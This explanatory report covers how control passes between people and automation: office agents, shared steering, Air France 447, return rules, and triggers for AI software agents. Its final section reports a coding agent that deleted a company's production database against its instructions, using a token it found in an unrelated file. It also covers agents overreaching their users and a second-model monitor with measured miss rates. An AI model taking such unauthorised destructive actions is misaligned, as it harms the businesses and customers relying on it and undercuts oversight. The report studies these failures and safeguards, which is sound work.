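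A simple rule is sometimes enough. In the auctions, costs and the pattern of bids changed little from one meeting to the next, so the researchers replaced the full model with three lines of code that left the decision open for a time and then let the agent make it. When they ran the code on records of three past auctions, it closed them at roughly the same times as the full model.

Some users arrived a minute or two early because they worried that their agent would decide they were late and postpone the meeting. Others felt they had less privacy because the agents posted their locations on a web page.

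### Safety constraints

Some users wanted more say over when their agents acted alone. Scerri and colleagues let them forbid or require particular actions and situations. Some users, for example, forbade their agents from rescheduling a meeting to lunchtime. A user who could always answer from the office could require the agent to ask them there.

When applying these constraints, the planner rules out any action that could lead to a forbidden situation, even several steps later. Prohibitions take priority over requirements, and both take priority over expected utility. A ban on cancelling meetings would therefore hold even if the agent badly misjudged how soon its user would answer.

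The researchers proved that the method obeys the constraints within the model, but the proof doesn't cover faulty inputs. For example, if the location data wrongly place a user outside the office, a rule for the office will not apply.

The constraints still left the planner many decisions. The researchers combined ten constraints from all the users, more than any one user had been able or willing to supply, and eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states.

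### When the agent asks most often

The researchers also varied the penalties in the model and counted the states in which the policy was to ask the user. The agent asked in the most states, and so acted least autonomously, when the penalty for rescheduling was in a middle range. If the penalty is low, a mistake does little harm and the agent can act alone. If it is very high, the agent can rule out rescheduling without asking. In the middle range, the right choice is less clear and the user's knowledge is more useful.

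Varying the penalty for making colleagues wait produced the same pattern. When this penalty was very high, the agent acted alone rather than wait for an answer, even though its decisions were poor. Higher stakes therefore do not always lead to more human involvement. These results come from computed policies, and the researchers did not vary the penalty for real users.

They also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers with different response rates and abilities. In 70% of cases, the best strategy included more than one transfer. When the penalty for waiting rose very slowly, the agent usually did best by giving the decision to the most capable person and waiting. When the penalty rose quickly, it usually gave that person a brief chance to answer and then decided alone. Longer sequences of transfers were most useful when the penalty rose at a rate between these extremes.

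### When both can keep switching

Friday's model ends once somebody makes the decision, but when a person and a machine share the steering of a vehicle, control may pass between them many times. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) describes this as a game in which both players try to minimise the same total cost. At each step, either player can do nothing or try to change who has control.

Let C<sub>H</sub> be the expected future cost if the human has control from the next step, and C<sub>A</sub> the cost if the machine does. Taking part in a switch costs the human h, for example in attention, and costs the machine a. If the human has control, both must agree to give it to the machine, and the switch is worthwhile when C<sub>H</sub> − C<sub>A</sub> is greater than h + a. If the machine has control, the human can also try to override it, and succeeds with probability p.

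| Option when the machine has control | Expected future cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | C<sub>A</sub> |
| Agree on a handover | C<sub>H</sub> + h + a |
| The human tries to override | p × C<sub>H</sub> + (1 − p) × C<sub>A</sub> + h |

Suppose the cost is 20 with the machine in control (C<sub>A</sub>) and 16 with the human in control (C<sub>H</sub>), and switching adds 2 for the human (h) and 1 for the machine (a). An agreed handover then has a total cost of 19, which is lower than leaving the machine in control. An override with an 80% chance of success has an expected cost of 18.8, which makes it the best option. With a 60% chance, its expected cost is 19.6, and the agreed handover is better. An override avoids the machine's switching cost but may fail after the human has already made the effort to switch. It can be the best option only if its chance of success, p, is at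 least h ÷ (h + a), which is two thirds in this example.

Switching costs also produce hysteresis. With agreed handovers, control passes between the human and the system only if the one taking over has an expected cost at least 3 points lower than the one handing over.

The published conditions do not compare an agreed handover with no change. They select a handover when C<sub>A</sub> − C<sub>H</sub> exceeds a ÷ (1 − p), unless an override is better. When p is 0.6, that limit is 2.5, but an agreed handover costs 3. If C<sub>H</sub> were 17.2, the conditions would select a handover with a total cost of 20.2, although leaving the machine in control would cost 20. Designers can avoid this error by calculating all three costs and choosing the lowest.

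The meaning of p also varies. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) uses it for the probability that an attempted override succeeds. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) uses it for the likelihood that the human overrides at all, and proposes estimating it from how often the human has done so before. If a person rarely intervenes but their override button always works, using the frequency of past overrides as the probability of success would make them seem much less able to take control than they are.

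### Results from simulated people

In all three papers, Banik and Hovakimyan test the rules only in simulation, with a mathematical controller in place of the human. In *Flip Co-op*, a simulated vehicle follows a straight road, a curve and another straight section. In a lane-keeping simulation, they found that optimal switching reduced the worst-case cost by about 19% compared with leaving the machine in control, but by only about 1% compared with leaving the simulated human in control.

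The third paper simulates a small drone that has to descend to a target height within three seconds. The table gives the average cost over 1,000 runs.

| Who had control | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Machine throughout | 45.6 |
| Simulated human throughout | 43.2 |
| Human only when the error exceeded a fixed limit | 55.3 |
| Switching by the optimal rule | 40.5 |

The optimal rule's cost was 6% below the simulated human's and 11% below the machine's. (In their conclusion, Banik and Hovakimyan give 35% and 47%, which do not match these results.)

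The rule had an advantage over the fixed limit because it used the correct value of p and the same costs that determined the score. The fixed limit was a single value that the researchers had not tuned. The simulations show that planning for switching costs can help when the model is right, but they do not show whether real operators would benefit. Banik and Hovakimyan leave experiments with people to future work.

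### Poor estimates in a crisis

An office assistant can learn response times from hundreds of ordinary meetings. Crises are rarer, and people may respond much more slowly because they are dealing with the same emergency. In the waiting example, the general rule is

best wait = response rate × (human value − agent value) ÷ (2 × k)

where the cost of delay is k × t² and k was 0.05. If the response rate falls from 0.2 to 0.05 a minute, the best wait falls from 8 minutes to 2. An agent that still waits 8 minutes gets an answer only 33% of the time. Its expected utility is 4.9, which is worse than the 6 it would get by acting at once.

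Poor estimates can also make the agent act too soon. In an unfamiliar situation, its decision may be worth 0 instead of 6. The agent should then wait 5 minutes even for the slower person, but if it overestimates its own ability, it will act after only 2. This error is hard to detect because the agent has little experience with such situations.

The human's decision may also be worse than the model assumes. Scerri and colleagues treated every answer about a meeting as correct, which is reasonable when people are reporting their own plans. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) discusses disaster-response simulations in which human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse. The human could see the overall situation but might lack accurate, timely information about each agent's surroundings. The paper concludes that agents should neither accept nor reject human input blindly.

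Each calculation also covers only one decision, although Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that sending one person several questions lowers the chance of a prompt answer to any of them. The backlog during the San Francisco power cut is an example. Designers can include the current queue in the estimate and lower the expected response rate when recent questions have gone unanswered.

They can also make the agent's decisions easier to reverse, which Scerri and colleagues suggest for future work. If a user could correct most mistakes afterwards, the agent's decision in the original example might be worth 9 instead of 6. The best wait would then fall from 8 minutes to 2, and a missing answer would do much less harm.

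## Carrying out the switch and returning control

After a trigger fires or an operator requests a change, the system still has to transfer the task from one party to the other. Even if a car requests a handover at the right moment, it can leave the road if the driver does not realise that it has stopped steering.

### The steps of a switch

The table follows a handover from start to finish, using a car that cannot drive itself through roadworks.

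| Step | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the switch and its reason | "Please take over: roadworks ahead" | The driver does not notice the change, or looks for the wrong problem |
| Pass on the state of the task and the time left | "Car on your left, 12 seconds" | The driver swerves into the next lane or acts too late |
| Confirm that the receiver has control | The driver holds the wheel and looks at the road | The car stops steering before the driver starts |
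| Record the change | The display shows "Manual", and the car logs the time and the trigger | The driver later forgets who is steering, and investigators cannot reconstruct what happened |

Pilots use a similar routine with each other. One says "you have control" and the other answers "I have control". O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation works better when it follows the kind of etiquette human crews use, but that designers have few detailed guidelines for building it.

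The system should keep control until the receiver confirms, or start its fallback if it cannot continue. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, points out that stopping immediately can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or bearing a load. Such a robot needs a way to hold its position while it waits for confirmation.

When a machine takes control in an emergency, there is no time for these steps, so the explanation may have to come afterwards. The person still needs to know at once that the machine has control, or they may work against it.

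### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about what the automation is doing. During a transfer, the person can be wrong about whether they or the automation has control. Nobody steers if the driver thinks the automation is still steering after it has stopped, and the two work against each other if the driver starts steering before the automation has released control.

Inagaki experienced the first case on an expressway near Tokyo, while testing a car that could keep itself in its lane. Inagaki and colleagues report that he was gripping the wheel tightly to imitate a tense driver. The computer classified him as not actively driving, based on the force on the wheel, and gave him the steering. He heard a voice message but did not understand it. At the next gentle curve he expected the car to turn, but it went straight and crossed the lane boundary.

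The car had announced the switch without confirming that the driver understood and agreed. According to Inagaki and colleagues, its message was of the form "I will hand over control to you in a few seconds," so a driver who missed it would get control anyway. If the car had asked "Shall I let you drive yourself?", it would have kept steering while it waited for an answer. They argue that switching without consent, which an emergency may require, can surprise drivers in calm conditions, when there is time to ask.

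This was a single incident, and the researchers had deliberately not read the manual closely because most drivers don't. It shows that an announcement can fail, but not how often.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The facts below come from the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French agency that investigated the crash.

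The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law, which does not prevent pilots from stalling the aircraft.

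The trigger was objective, and it fired correctly, since the measured speeds no longer agreed and the automation could not rely on them. Unlike the 737 MAX's software, which had acted on a false reading, this autopilot disengaged when its data became unreliable. But it gave the crew control at night and in turbulence, with no time to prepare.

The crew did complete one of the steps when the copilot in the right seat said "I have the controls" almost immediately. This confirmed who was flying, but not that he understood what he had taken over.

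The low thrust setting was also easy to miss. The automatic thrust control had been slowing the aircraft slightly, so the engines were at 84% when level flight needed about 95%, and the thrust then locked near 84%. The copilot pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, which slowed it much more. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the investigators as attributing his excessive inputs to startle and emotional shock.

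The other copilot recognised that they had lost the speed readings, but neither pilot connected this with the procedure for losing them. The left display showed a valid speed again after 29 seconds. By then the aircraft was about 50 knots slower and still climbing. The stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it.

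Some of the automation then returned without either pilot announcing it. The flight director, a pair of bars that suggest how to steer, had disappeared from the displays and came back in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. BEA considers it likely that the copilot tried to follow the bars without realising the mode had changed. The procedure for unreliable airspeed recommends switching the flight director off.

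The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the aircraft was flying so slowly and descending so steeply that the computers treated the speed readings as invalid. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

Control passed badly between the people too. The captain had left without formally naming a deputy. The copilot who was flying was implicitly the deputy, but the other had more than twice his flying hours and took the lead after the autopilot disconnected. At 2:11:37, the more experienced copilot said "controls to the left" and took control, and his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so. The captain returned about five seconds later and needed an account of what had happened, but the copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. The aircraft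 hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

A better handover might have helped. The aircraft could still measure its pitch without the Pitot probes, so a different design could have held the nose steady and set enough thrust for level flight while showing the crew what had failed. Such a fallback would need testing in turbulence and with other faults. The accident also had causes other than the design of the switch. BEA studied earlier flights that lost reliable airspeed in cruise, whose crews survived and described their doubts about the stall warning. It also found that pilots had no practice flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is small.

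### Abrupt and gradual switches

An abrupt switch makes it clear who is in control, but the receiver gets the whole task at once. In a gradual switch, the applied command is a weighted mix of the two:

applied command = α × human command + (1 − α) × machine command

During a handover to the driver, the weight α on the driver's steering input rises from 0 to 1, and the machine's input has weight 1 − α. Suppose α rises steadily over 5 seconds, and after 2 seconds the driver is turning the wheel 10 degrees while the machine's command is 5 degrees. The applied angle is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5, or 7 degrees.

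Mixing works well only if the driver and the machine have roughly the same plan. The driver might steer 20 degrees left around an obstacle while the machine steers 20 degrees right. Either plan would be safe by itself, but if α is 0.5, the two cancel out and the car goes straight into the obstacle.

A fixed schedule also ignores how well the driver is doing. Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, propose setting the weight by the driver's steering error:

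α = 1 − min(0.5 + k₁ × distance from the path + k₂ × error in direction, 1)

The constants k₁ and k₂ set how much each error lowers the driver's weight. With invented values of 0.2 per metre and 0.02 per degree, a driver whose vehicle is 1 metre off the path and pointing 5 degrees away from it would have a weight of 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. A driver with no error would have a weight of 0.5.

Shehmar and colleagues model the driver and the machine as two players who each choose a steering force by balancing the effort of steering against the harm of leaving the path. The weight changes how much staying on the path counts for each player, rather than mixing their steering commands directly.

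The driver models were based on ten people following a set route in a simulator. The models were then run through lane changes at 120 km/h, with the transition starting 3 seconds into each run and ending at 8 seconds. An abrupt switch produced the largest total error. In a double lane change, equal sharing reduced the error by about 11%. The adaptive rule reduced it most, by about 14%, although it is unclear from the paper whether this is relative to the abrupt switch or to equal sharing. In a single lane change, one driver's modelled steering ranged from −2.0 to +1.9 after an abrupt switch, but only from −0.9 to +0.9 with the adaptive rule.

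The test favours the adaptive rule in several ways. The abrupt switch removed all help at 3 seconds, while the adaptive rule could keep helping until 8 seconds. The error score also includes the driver's steering, so it improves whenever the machine does some of the steering. And when α falls, the simulated driver cares less about the path and steers more gently, whereas a real driver who is drifting off the road may steer harder, against the machine.

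The rule isn't completely gradual either, because the driver's weight can jump from 0 to 0.5 at the start and must jump from 0.5 or less to 1 at the end. No one experienced any of these transitions, and Shehmar and colleagues leave live takeovers to future work.

### Traded and shared steering with real drivers

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of dividing steering between the driver and the automation, using 24 people in a driving simulator. In shared control, both applied force to the wheel throughout. In traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, and took over again later.

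The drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h. In each automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the collision. Each driver completed four trials with each kind of control.

Drivers reacted faster with shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations. They also applied less peak force and kept a longer time to collision. A driver who already feels the wheel moving may notice a wrong turn sooner. But the software detected reactions differently in the two modes, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time.

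Drivers also rated their control as more sufficient with shared steering than with traded control. Some wrote that the abrupt changes in traded control forced them to readjust. In both modes, forces that opposed their intentions reduced their sense of control.

George and colleagues found that slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what they expected. They suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which may make drivers feel more in control. The finding makes a driver's sense of control a poor substitute for measuring safety.

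The researchers treat the results as preliminary. The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from a university community, and the researchers kept both modes simple. The traded mode gave no warnings or handover requests, so the experiment does not show that shared control is better than a well-announced switch.

### Who may end a machine takeover

When a machine hands control back after a takeover, the person may be no more ready for it than before. If an F-16 pilot is still unconscious when the ground collision avoidance system returns control, the system has to be ready to act again.

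With soft protection, the person can end the takeover at any time, while with hard protection the machine keeps control until its own stopping condition is met. In either case, the system needs to record the person's objection, which the original 737 MAX software did not do. A safer rule blocks the same trigger after an override until the condition that set it off has cleared or an independent measurement confirms the danger.

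The system also has to distinguish deliberate overrides from accidental ones. In the traded mode that George and colleagues tested, a torque of 0.2 newton metres on the steering wheel was enough to override the automation. On a wheel of ordinary size, that is about the weight of a small apple hanging from the rim. This low threshold makes it easy to intervene, but a resting hand or a bump could also switch off the automation.

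An accidental override can be fatal if nobody notices it. In 1972, while the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 was trying to fix a landing-gear light near Miami, one of the pilots probably switched off the autopilot's altitude hold by leaning on the control column. The aircraft descended slowly into the Everglades, and about 100 people died.

Requiring the driver to push for longer would prevent some accidental overrides, but a car at 120 km/h travels 17 metres with every extra half second of delay. It is usually better to obey the driver at once and announce clearly that the automation is off. A driver who only bumped the wheel can then switch it back on.

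The machine can take back control more slowly. In George and colleagues' experiment, it waited until the driver's force had stayed below the threshold for more than a second, then gradually increased its own. This avoids a sudden tug on the wheel, but the machine also resumes steering when a driver relaxes without meaning to hand back control. A driver who relaxed before passing the motorcyclist could have got the same faulty steering back.

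### Hysteresis and minimum hold times

A return rule also has to prevent rapid switching. Suppose the system measures workload on a scale from 0 to 1 every 10 seconds. The table compares a single threshold of 0.8 with a rule that switches automation on at 0.8 and off at 0.6.

| Time (seconds) | Workload score | Single threshold | On at 0.8, off at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | Off | Off |
| 10 | 0.81 | On | On |
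| 20 | 0.78 | Off | On |
| 30 | 0.82 | On | On |
| 40 | 0.79 | Off | On |
| 50 | 0.83 | On | On |
| 60 | 0.71 | Off | On |
| 70 | 0.64 | Off | On |
| 80 | 0.59 | Off | Off |

The single threshold causes six switches, and the pair of thresholds causes two. However, hysteresis keeps the automation on for another 20 seconds after the workload has dropped to 0.71.

The table is for a score that measures the demands of the situation, whoever is doing the work. A score that measures the operator's workload will fall as soon as the automation helps. If the automation lowers it by 0.25, a score of 0.82 drops to 0.57. This is below 0.6, so the system gives the task back to the operator. The score then returns to 0.82, and the automation switches on again.

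The gap between the thresholds must therefore exceed the workload that the automation removes. In this case, the lower threshold must be below 0.8 − 0.25, or 0.55. Setting it at 0.5 would leave a small margin, because the operator's score would be about 0.75 after taking back control.

A minimum hold time keeps the automation on for a set period after each switch. With a hold of 30 seconds, the faulty rule would still return the task too early, but at most once every 30 seconds. The hold should delay only automatic returns. An operator's request for control or a fault in the automation should end the hold immediately.

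### A modelling study of return rules

*Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling and Evaluation of Adaptive Automation* (Rusnock, 2013) compared these rules in a computer model. The simulated operator watched a map for changes and looked for threats found by unmanned vehicles. When the operator's workload score reached a set value, the automation took over watching the map.

Rusnock first varied the threshold for switching on. Thresholds from 10 to 24 gave similar results, as did those from 25 to 40, but workload was noticeably higher at 25 than at 24. The score probably jumps between a few values as the operator starts and finishes tasks, so changing the threshold matters only if it crosses one of those values.

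Rusnock then kept the upper threshold fixed at 24 and tried different rules for switching off. The table gives the average workload in two of the six conditions.

| Rule for returning the map to the operator | Medium rate of map changes | High rate of threats |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 14.3 | 20.6 |
| Return below 24 (no gap) | 11.6 | 16.5 |
| Return below 15 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| Return below 5 | 9.7 | 13.1 |
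| Return below 24, after at least 1 second | 8.9 | 13.0 |
| Return below 24, after at least 10 seconds | 6.2 | 11.3 |
| Return below 24, after at least 30 seconds | 5.0 | 10.5 |

In all six conditions, every hold time reduced workload more than any of the lower thresholds did. Most of the benefit came within the first 10 seconds. Holds of at least 5 seconds generally brought workload into the target range of 1.5 to 7.5, except when threats were most frequent.

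The hold times also reduced situation awareness more. Rusnock concludes that hold times are better for lowering workload and thresholds are better for keeping the operator informed. However, the model measured awareness by how long the operator watched the map and how many changes they found, and both must fall when the automation monitors the map instead. The results may therefore mostly reflect how long the automation was on, and a threshold that kept it on equally long might have done just as well.

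The basic model's workload scores agreed well with ratings from real people, but nobody used the adaptive version. In the model, the work of watching the map ends as soon as the automation starts. Rowan measured lingering workload in people, so holds as short as 1 second would probably help real operators less than they helped the simulated one.

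## Triggers for AI agents that act through software

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. It chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next one, often dozens of times for a single task. Most transfers of control go from the agent to a person. The agent pauses and asks someone to approve an action or answer a question.

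Waiting is a better fallback for software than for a car, because a paused program usually stays in the same state. But a harmful action can finish in seconds, and the person may be away or supervising other agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

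### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

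1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that a login credential did not match.
2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file.
4. It used the token to send a delete command to the cloud provider, Railway. Railway's system obeyed at once, and the volume held the production data.

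The deletion took 9 seconds. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old, so when customers arrived on Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of their bookings. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports that Railway later recovered the data.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked why it had run one anyway, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) shows that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

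The instruction failed because it depended on the agent to follow it. The table shows what conditions outside the model would have done.

| Condition outside the model | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| The token allows only changes to web domains | Railway rejects the command |
| The token works only in staging | Railway rejects the command, because the volume is in production |
| Deletion needs a confirmation that the agent cannot give, such as a code sent to a phone | Nothing happens until a person answers |
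| Deletion takes effect after 48 hours | The command goes through, but the company can undo it |
| A monitor blocks searches for credentials | The agent probably never finds the token |
| A limit on spending or steps | None, because one cheap command was enough |

A narrower token would have been the most direct protection. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that tokens for a single project or environment already existed, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Such tokens confine an agent to one project or environment but do not limit what it can do there. If PocketOS needed the token for its production domains, a token restricted to production would still have allowed the deletion.

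A confirmation would have worked only if the person understood what they were approving. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, and nothing in it referred to production, so someone who saw only that line could easily have approved it.

The 48-hour delay needs no judgement about the command, so it also protects against people's mistakes. Railway's website had this delay, but the programming interface that the agent used did not. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the interface now has it too.

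### Five kinds of trigger

Designers of software agents mostly use five kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What the system measures | Who evaluates it | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Whether the action is irreversible, affects outsiders or costs money | Fixed rules, or a model that labels each tool | Gives a tool the wrong label, or treats its safe and dangerous uses alike |
| Permission boundary | Whether the action stays within the allowed files, accounts and networks | The operating system or the service that receives the command | Misses harm inside the boundary and stops useful work outside it |
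| Limit on spending or steps | The total so far | A counter | Misses a single harmful action and stops long but legitimate tasks |
| Uncertainty | The agent's confidence, or whether it has noticed missing information | The agent | Misses confident mistakes and asks needless questions |
| Separate monitor | Whether the action is dangerous and the user has authorised it | A second model | Misjudges what the user agreed to |

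*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to sort actions by type. The system first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any on a safe list, and asks a person about the rest. The lists depend on whether someone could undo the action and how much damage it could do.

Somebody has to label the tools, including any new ones the agent discovers while it works. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model label tools from their names and descriptions, and compared its labels with those of three people. If a user had banned a whole category of action, such as deleting, the system would have failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model had low confidence reduced the misses only to 11%,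 because the model was confident in most of its wrong labels, and raised the needless stops to 7%. A label also covers every use of a tool, even though sending code to a private store may be routine and sending the same code to a public one may be a leak.

A permission boundary avoids much of this labelling. In a sandbox, the agent works in a closed area and needs permission only to reach outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The boundary has to be in the right place, and at PocketOS it was not. An agent can stay inside the boundary and still do more than the user wanted, according to several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

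A counter is simple and hard to trick, but it measures quantity rather than harm. In Yan's experiment, the simulated agent tried to buy travel insurance for $12 and an airport lounge pass for $25, neither of which the user had requested. A $50 limit would have allowed both. A limit on each purchase would also allow a long series of small purchases, much as Friday's rules did not account for the combined harm of postponing a meeting almost 50 times.

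There is little evidence on how well such limits work, though some users want them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it exceeded the expected amount, compared with 20% of the others.

### A separate monitor

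In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no review. The second model checks most other actions. It makes a quick decision first, then reasons more carefully about any action it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse cannot affect its decision.

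Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick decision, then careful reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false triggers but more than doubles the misses. The estimate rests on only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up code changes as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

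A false trigger does little harm in this design because it does not immediately involve a person. The monitor tells the agent why it blocked the action, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Control passes to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user to ask, the process ends instead.

The monitor's rules forbid searching stored credentials for a working access token, which is similar to how the PocketOS agent found its token. But PocketOS was using Cursor, so this monitor was not running.

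### What only the agent can notice

Rules, boundaries and counters run in ordinary software between the agent and the services it uses, so they apply whatever the agent decides. A monitor is also separate from the agent, but it is a model and can make its own mistakes. Stopping to ask depends on the agent's own judgement. The agent will not ask if it is confidently wrong, and hidden instructions in a web page or file can mislead it. A threshold on the agent's confidence score also depends on the agent, even if outside software applies the threshold, because the agent produces the score.

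But outside checks have little information about what the user meant. Suppose a manager asks for a quarterly report and means the company's financial quarters, but the agent uses calendar quarters. The report is wrong even though every action was cheap, permitted and reversible. Only the agent is in a position to notice the ambiguity and ask the manager which quarters to use.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents do this. They removed or muddled three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about that information. Each model had three attempts at a task.

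| Model | Database tasks solved with full information | Solved when the agent had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |

No model solved more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask. The scoring explains part of the fall, because an agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps will ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. In ordinary work, resolving three of the four may still be useful. Newer models have also replaced the spring 2026 models used in the tests. Trinh and colleagues found that training a smaller model to ask better questions improved its results, so training can reduce this weakness.

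When an agent receives missing information also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at a set point in the task, whether or not the agent had asked. For tasks that use a variety of software tools, the table gives the share that agents solved in at least one of three attempts. "Goal" means the instructions did not make clear what to produce, and "input" means they did not say which data to use.

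| When the information arrives | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that is unsure of its goal should therefore ask almost immediately. By 30% of the way through a task, only about a quarter of the benefit of asking remains. Information about inputs loses its value more gradually, but near the end it may do more harm than good, perhaps because the agent disrupts work that was nearly finished. These groups were small, with 5 to 28 combinations of task and model in each. On code repair tasks, however, telling the agent about a missing rule still helped 90% of the way through.

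Some gaps appear only once work has begun, so an agent can't resolve them all by asking questions at the start. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

Gulati and colleagues also observed three models that could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, they were on average 43% and 50% of the way through, which is far too late for a question about the goal.

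Anthropic reports that, in everyday use, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. On the most complex tasks it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest. About 35% of its stops are to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to seek approval for an action. These figures do not measure whether it asks at the right moments.

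### Approval prompts and interruptions

The simplest trigger is to ask a person before every action that might matter. This puts the person in control in principle, but people who see many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they object when a prompt gives them a real decision.

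In a direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

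The experiment is good evidence that people miss dangerous prompts, but it probably exaggerates the monitor's advantage. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. People who approve prompts without reading them also get through more prompts, so the group that reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic, which sells the product, also designed the comparison. The company advises users to keep reviewing actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

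Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect of the command clear. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

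Users who are careful in other ways often approve actions without looking closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may be more likely both to hear of such problems and to approve without close review, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

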